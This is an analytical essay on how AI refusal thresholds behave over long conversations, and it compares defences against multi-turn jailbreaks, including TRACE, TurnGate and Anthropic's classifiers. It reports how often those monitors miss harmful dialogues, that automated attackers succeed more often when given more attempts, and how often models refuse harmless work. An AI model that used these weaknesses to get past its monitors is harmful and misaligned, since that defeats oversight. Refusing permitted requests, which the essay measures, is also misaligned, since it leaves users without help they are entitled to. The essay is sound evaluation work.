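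On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a single conversation can contain replies from two models with different refusal thresholds. Researchers should record which model wrote each reply, whether a filter intervened, and whether the model itself declined. They should also keep conversations that a filter ended, because otherwise the data on later turns will come only from conversations that no filter ended.

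Scores also change when a developer updates the test. Anthropic attributes differences between its cards to such routine updates. The reported rate at which Fable 5 avoided helping with harmful single prompts on claude.ai rose from 98.51% in the Opus 5 card to 99.54% in the Fable 5.1 card, so the reported failure rate fell by about two-thirds. Between the same cards, the model's reported rate of false refusals rose from 0.49% to 0.59%, and its multi-turn score on suicide and self-harm rose from 96% to 100%.

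A comparison over time has to fix the version of everything involved, including the tested model, the simulated user, the judge, the system prompt and the requests. If a provider doesn't offer fixed versions, researchers can run all the conversation histories in the same period and in random order, so that an unannounced update would affect every condition about equally.

The user's account can also affect refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusal boundary more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also has a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from several conversations. In a product that uses these features, the account's history may therefore affect even the first request in a new chat, and sending hundreds of harmful test requests from one account could change later results. Tests of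 such a product need a separate account for each condition, or access to the model without these safeguards.

### From one turn to forty turns

A small rate of false refusals per turn can affect many long conversations. If a model refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and each turn is independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in 40 turns is

1 − 0.995^40 = 18%.

The same calculation gives 17% for Opus 5 on claude.ai, where the rate is 0.47% per turn, and 3.5% through the API, where the rate is 0.09%. These figures apply only to a conversation of 40 requests like Anthropic's test prompts, all on sensitive subjects. An ordinary conversation would contain few such requests.

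Turns are not independent if one refusal makes another more likely. Let a be the chance of refusing after an answer and b the chance of refusing after a refusal. The chance of at least one refusal in n turns is still 1 − (1 − a)^n, because b has no effect until after the first refusal. But once a refusal occurs, the run of refusals lasts 1/(1 − b) turns on average if the conversation is long enough. The table shows the effect over 40 turns when a is 0.5%.

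| Chance of refusing after a refusal | Conversations with any refusal | Share of all turns refused | Refusals per affected conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 18% | 0.5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 18% | 1.0% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 18% | 3.8% | 8.3 |
| 100% (permanent) | 18% | 9.6% | 21.2 |

In every row, 18% of users meet a refusal. These users typically lose only one answer if turns are independent, but lose about half the conversation on average if refusals are permanent. A test on single prompts would give 0.5% in all four cases, because it measures only a.

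Averaging over whole conversations can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a study finds that a model refused 0.5% of harmless turns in 40-turn conversations. If refusals were independent across turns, 18% of the conversations contained at least one. If b, the chance that the model refuses again right after a refusal, was 90%, only about 2.5% of conversations contained any refusals, but each of those contained around eight. The average doesn't show whether refusals mildly annoyed many people or made the model nearly useless to a few.

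Refusals can also cluster without any carryover, because some users ask about riskier subjects than others. Suppose 5% of users are crime novelists whose harmless questions each have an independent 10% chance of refusal, while everyone else's are always answered. The average rate is again 0.5%, but nearly 99% of the novelists will be refused at least once within 40 turns.

Developers could make these cases visible by publishing the share of conversations with any false refusal and the average length of a run of refusals, alongside the rate per turn. Those figures wouldn't distinguish carryover from risky subjects, since both produce runs. Comparing the refused and answered histories can, because they have the same user messages and differ only in the model's replies.

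## Ways to steady the threshold, and what they cost

Multi-turn jailbreaks and false refusals are opposite errors, and the refusal threshold affects both. A defence that stops jailbreaks only by lowering the threshold also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, while one that helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both errors. Researchers have to measure both to show which kind of defence they have found.

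In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) did this for several defenses of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran seven kinds of automated multi-turn attack with 120 harmful goals, then sent harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The last two columns of the table are not in the study. They give d' and c, calculated by counting a failed attack as a refusal of a harmful request and anything short of a full answer as a refusal of a harmless one.

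| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered in full | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.9% | 93.0% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Self-Reminder-MT (instruction) | 44.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 3 (outside filter) | 55.1% | 90.3% | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| X-Guard (multi-turn training) | 44.4% | 87.5% | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| Red-Queen-Guard (multi-turn training) | 37.5% | 78.8% | 1.12 | 0.24 |
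| STAIR (training to reason about safety) | 31.4% | 53.1% | 0.56 | −0.20 |
| TRACE, first training stage | 29.0% | 90.1% | 1.84 | 0.37 |
| TRACE, both stages | 14.5% | 93.3% | 2.56 | 0.22 |

The attacks ran over several turns and often allowed repeated tries, whereas the harmless prompts had no earlier turns. The values of d' and c are therefore useful only for comparing the systems with one another. For example, STAIR stopped more attacks than X-Guard, but only by refusing far more readily.

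### Instructions

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, because a developer can add or remove it without retraining the model. Self-Reminder-MT, which reminds the model to respond responsibly, cut the attack success rate by 31 percentage points, but it also cut the rate of full answers to harmless prompts by 32 points. The refusal threshold fell by 1.0, and the model got worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The claude.ai system prompt also seemed to make Opus 5 stricter without improving its judgement.

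A developer can also give the instruction to a second model that monitors the conversation. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such monitors on dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. In half of them, the user pursued a harmful goal through innocent-looking questions. The other half used similar vocabulary for harmless purposes.

When instructed to infer the user's intention from the dialogue, GPT-5.2, acting as the monitor, let through 75.2% of the harmless dialogues and missed 62.3% of the harmful ones. With the same instruction, GPT-OSS-120B missed only 4.5% of the harmful dialogues but let through just 2.3% of the harmless ones. Because it blocked nearly everything, its low miss rate isn't evidence that it can tell harmful dialogues from harmless ones. A developer who copies a prompt from one model to another may get a very different threshold.

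### Training on whole conversations

X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard were trained on attack conversations paired with safe replies. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts somewhat better than the undefended model, but they also refused more harmless prompts. TRACE cut attack success much further without increasing refusals of harmless prompts.

Before each reply, TRACE writes an assessment that lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, such as gradual escalation, then scores a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the user's intent from 1 to 10. It combines these into a risk score. A score of 1 or 2 leads to a full answer, 3 to a limited one, and 4 or 5 to a refusal. Miah and colleagues included both interpretations so that a sensitive subject wouldn't immediately trigger a refusal.

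In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate assessments that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for harmful and ordinary conversations. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate risk scores and suitable replies. It penalized a score one point too low twice as much as a score one point too high, which on its own would encourage refusals. But this stage also included harmless conversations, built from OR-Bench prompts, that gradually approached an alarming-sounding question. Both kinds of error fell from the first stage to the second. The training method changed between the stages, and apparently the data did too, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

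The tests for false refusal used only single prompts, even though the training data included harmless escalation. We therefore don't know how often TRACE would refuse a harmless user late in a sensitive conversation. In attacks, it flagged manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but it almost never did so in harmless conversations. This is encouraging, but the harmless test conversations were easy to recognize if they avoided sensitive subjects, as the ordinary conversations in the training data did. TRACE also requires extra computation, because it writes an average of 251 tokens of assessment per turn even in harmless conversations.

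*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a separate moderator, trained on multi-turn conversations, that warns the main model about hidden intent. Its abstract reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success and comparable general capability, but doesn't give a false refusal rate.

### Training on single prompts

Ordinary safety training tends to raise both refusal rates together. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes this to similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. When a model learns to give response y to prompt x, its probability of giving the same response to another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

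ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

Here K measures how much a training step on x also changes the model's output for x′. K is high when x and x′ come from different groups of prompts, so training the model to refuse prompts in one group also makes it more likely to refuse those in the other.

The proposed remedy adds a contrastive stage before safety training. This stage shows the model both groups and pushes their activations apart in a middle layer. The table compares ordinary safety training with and without this stage. The harmless prompts are the hard subset of OR-Bench. The d' calculation treats the share of safe replies as a refusal rate.

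| Model | Harmless prompts answered, without → with | Safe replies to harmful prompts, without → with | d', without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 1.17 → 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 1.23 → 2.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 1.70 → 2.38 |

Discrimination improved in all three models, and the smallest made fewer errors of both kinds. Simply adding the harmless prompts to the safety-training data was less effective and left Llama-3-8B's rate at 59%. The contrastive stage did reduce the models' knowledge somewhat; for example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%.

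Changing the wording of refusals in the training data can also help. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals that gave a stock sentence followed by a reason, and it answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When the refusals gave only a reason, it answered 66% if the reasons were generic and 80% if they named the problem with the particular request.

Specific reasons raised compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 4% on one set of prompts and from 2% to 5% on another. On the second set, the model became better at telling requests apart (d' rose from 1.77 to 2.49) and more permissive (c rose from −1.17 to −0.40). The estimate of d' is imprecise because it depends on a handful of harmful replies.

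Both of these training methods were tested on prompts without earlier turns. They can help a model better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at the start of a conversation, but earlier turns might still shift its threshold as much as before.

### Judging the answer

OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5, address a different weakness of refusal training. Yuan and colleagues show that a model trained to judge the user's intent may answer a neutrally worded question in full technical detail but refuse the same question when it sounds malicious. Their method rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within limits on what the answer may contain.

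To isolate the effect, researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether their safety training used safe completion or refusal. Human reviewers compared the replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion version's replies as clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion version more helpful on 53% of prompts and the refusal-trained version more helpful on 30%.

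These figures cover safety and helpfulness but don't include a false-refusal rate. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than a point on an automatic judge's scale of 1 to 4, was on malicious prompts. A model should usually refuse those, so much of the gain came from better explanations and safer alternatives. The gains on harmless prompts were small. The method probably reduces false refusals, since a partial answer can replace a refusal, but we can't calculate d' from these results.

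A model that judges its answer should be less affected by a history that disguises the user's intent, because operational detail is dangerous however the user asks for it. Intent still matters under OpenAI's policy, which calls for a refusal when the user states a clear aim to cause harm. In long conversations, this approach can also miss harm that builds up over several partial answers, each acceptable alone. A safeguard can detect this only if it considers the new answer together with the earlier ones.

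### What a filter reads

TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built, reads the whole history, the current question and the model's draft reply before the user sees it. Its task is to find the first turn at which sending the draft would give the user enough information to cause harm. If xₜ is all of this text at turn t and g is the harmful goal, that turn is

t* = min{t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1}.

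Suff equals 1 when the text contains enough for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 otherwise. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite and TurnGate should let every reply through. Two users who ask identical questions can have different values of t*, because one received details and the other only general information.

The table shows how TurnGate and some alternatives performed on the dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. A harmful dialogue counts as missed if the monitor hasn't blocked it by t*.

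| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful dialogues missed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3% | 78.8% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2, instructed, full dialogue and draft | 82.6% | 78.7% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2, instructed, user's messages only | 64.8% | 41.2% | 0.60 |
| Small model trained on labels for whole dialogues | 60.9% | 8.9% | 1.62 |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 1.90 |

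Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor has to see the draft reply, and in principle they are right, since t* depends on it. But the instructed versions of GPT-5.2 and two other models discriminated worse when they saw the draft than when they saw only the user's messages. Llama Guard also received the full dialogue and caught almost nothing. Training seems to account for most of TurnGate's advantage. The same small model reached a d' of 1.62 when trained on labels for whole dialogues, but it blocked 62.9% of harmful dialogues too soon. Supervised training on labels for individual turns cut early blocks to 27.8%, but d' was only 1.30. Reinforcement learning on top of that produced TurnGate and raised d' to 1.90.

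TurnGate blocked 41.4% of harmful dialogues at exactly the right turn, t*, and 40.9% before it. Early blocks prevent harm, but an innocent person could have had the same conversation up to that point. The 83.4% pass rate is also less precise than it looks, because the harmless test dialogues came from only about 60 starting questions, with 20 dialogues for each. The margin of error is between 2 and 9 points, depending on how similar the dialogues from one question are.

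The defence performed much worse on a subject it wasn't trained on. A version trained on chemistry passed 97.4% of harmless chemistry dialogues and missed 11.8% of harmful ones, while a version trained only on cybersecurity passed 73.9% and missed 41.2% on the same subject. Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, but d', which measures how well the defence separates harmful from harmless dialogues, falls from 3.1 to 0.9. An automated attacker also succeeded more often when given more attempts, on 26% of goals with the smallest budget and nearly 68% with five times as many attempts.

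*THRD* (2026) instead evaluates some replies, including those late in a conversation, after the user has received them, and uses the result in its decision at the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful reply is rarely enough to cause harm but can show where a conversation is heading. Waiting avoids blocking a reply over a weak suspicion, but it can't stop the reply that completes the harmful information.

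Anthropic has also moved towards judging messages in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares an older system, which checked prompts and replies separately, with a classifier that judges each reply alongside the conversation that led to it. The researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of a sample of real conversations, so fewer successful attacks would indicate that a system was better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones.

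Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 to the newer one, or 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the newer system would do at least this well about a quarter of the time if both were equally vulnerable. The two systems also protected different Claude models.

The final version works in two stages. A check of the model's activations, which takes little compute, screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines the suspicious ones. The first stage can have a low threshold because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. If it flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second stage flags 0.5% of those, 0.05% are refused. The real system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the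 system needs about 1% extra compute.

An average false-alarm rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among people who work on a guarded subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier filters blocked 3.4% of ordinary chemistry questions on top of the model's own refusals. At that rate, someone who asks 40 independent chemistry questions has a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 2% if the rate were 0.05%.

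Giving a filter more of the conversation can also make it less reliable, since *LongGuard* found that filters miss far more unsafe text when harmless text surrounds it. A filter therefore needs both access to the history and enough training on long conversations to use it.

### What happens when a filter fires

A filter can withhold one reply, end the conversation or pass the request to another model. In its tests, TurnGate ends the conversation, so a harmless user loses the rest of it after one false alarm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a milder response. Flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, which may still answer them. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

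Falling back to a weaker model hurts a harmless user less than a refusal does, which can justify a stricter filter. If the fallback is a tenth as bad for that user, the earlier rule for weighing the two errors implies that the filter should act at odds of harm ten times lower. This assumes that the weaker model prevents harm as well as a refusal would. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 suggests that it sometimes doesn't, because Opus 4.8 was more likely to help with some prohibited requests.

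A fallback can also affect later turns, because the weaker model remains selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If a filter falsely flagged 0.05% of turns and nobody switched back, the weaker model would write about 1% of the replies in 40-turn conversations, twenty times the false-alarm rate.

Even switching back may not help, because the same filter can trigger again while the original request is still in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. A harmless user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. This resembles refusal carryover, but the cause is outside the model, so retraining wouldn't remove it.

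Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback just after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter on new examples. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5.

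Anthropic illustrates the change as a boundary moving through a safety margin of probably harmless requests, which would mean a higher threshold. It also says the filter now recognizes subtle differences more reliably, which would mean better discrimination. Distinguishing the two effects requires knowing how many harmful requests the filter missed before and after the change. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no rate.

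A hypothetical case shows why that rate matters. Suppose the launch filter caught 99% of harmful biology requests and flagged 50% of harmless ones, and almost all flagged requests were harmless. An 85% cut in flags would mean that only 7.5% of harmless requests were flagged. If the cut came only from moving the threshold, the filter would now catch 81% of harmful requests and miss nineteen times as many as before. To keep catching 99%, its d' would have to rise from 2.3 to 3.8.

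### OpenAI's safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI published no failure rate and didn't identify the cause. Dilution, persona drift and repeated chances to fail could each produce this pattern.

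A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some conversations showing acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Unlike Anthropic's fallback, this sends the conversation to a model that should handle it better, so a false alarm might only mean a slower reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

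OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training to connect a request with earlier warning signs. In long test conversations where the danger emerged gradually, OpenAI says safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, but the suicide and self-harm rate must have started at 67% or lower, since a 50% increase couldn't take it above 100%. That is well below the earlier 95%, but OpenAI designed the newer test around challenging cases, so the difference doesn't show that the model had become worse.

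OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note matters more than one in an ordinary reply, because it can affect a conversation in which the user can't see what went wrong.

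OpenAI checked for side effects by comparing everyday chats with and without the summaries, and found no meaningful difference in user preference. This is some evidence against large side effects, but everyday chats rarely include the harmless requests most at risk of refusal, such as those from a novelist writing about suicide. A better test would measure how often the model refuses those requests. Without that rate, it is unclear whether the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, applied a stricter threshold, or both.

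### Resetting or trimming the history

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier turns' effect on the threshold. In the hypothetical test with matched histories, a reset after a history of refusals would cut false refusals from 15% to 2% but raise harmful compliance from 2% to 5%. After a history of answers, a reset would cut harmful compliance from 15% to 5% but raise false refusals from 1% to 2%.

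Two real cases suggest that a reset can help. ChatGPT drew every unrelated image in conversations that didn't begin with the refused watermark request, and Anthropic's filters may keep triggering only while the flagged text remains in the conversation. Neither case includes a direct comparison of the same conversation before and after a reset.

Resetting a conversation discards evidence. If the reset removes a suspicious remark, a model that relies only on the conversation has to judge the next request as if the user had never made that remark. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to prevent this, but they record warning signs and may omit what makes a request harmless. A language student who has explained that alarming sentences are for translation practice would then have to explain this again.

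A developer could trim more selectively by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's replies with short summaries or placeholders. This would preserve what the user has revealed while removing much of the pattern of answers or refusals that the model might continue. Huang and colleagues' tests suggest that this would reduce answer quality only slightly, but the tests didn't measure refusals.

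An outside filter would still need the original replies to assess how much dangerous information the user has already received. A product could give the trimmed history to the model and the full history to the filter. The model would then have fewer misleading precedents, but the product would have to store and process two versions of the conversation.
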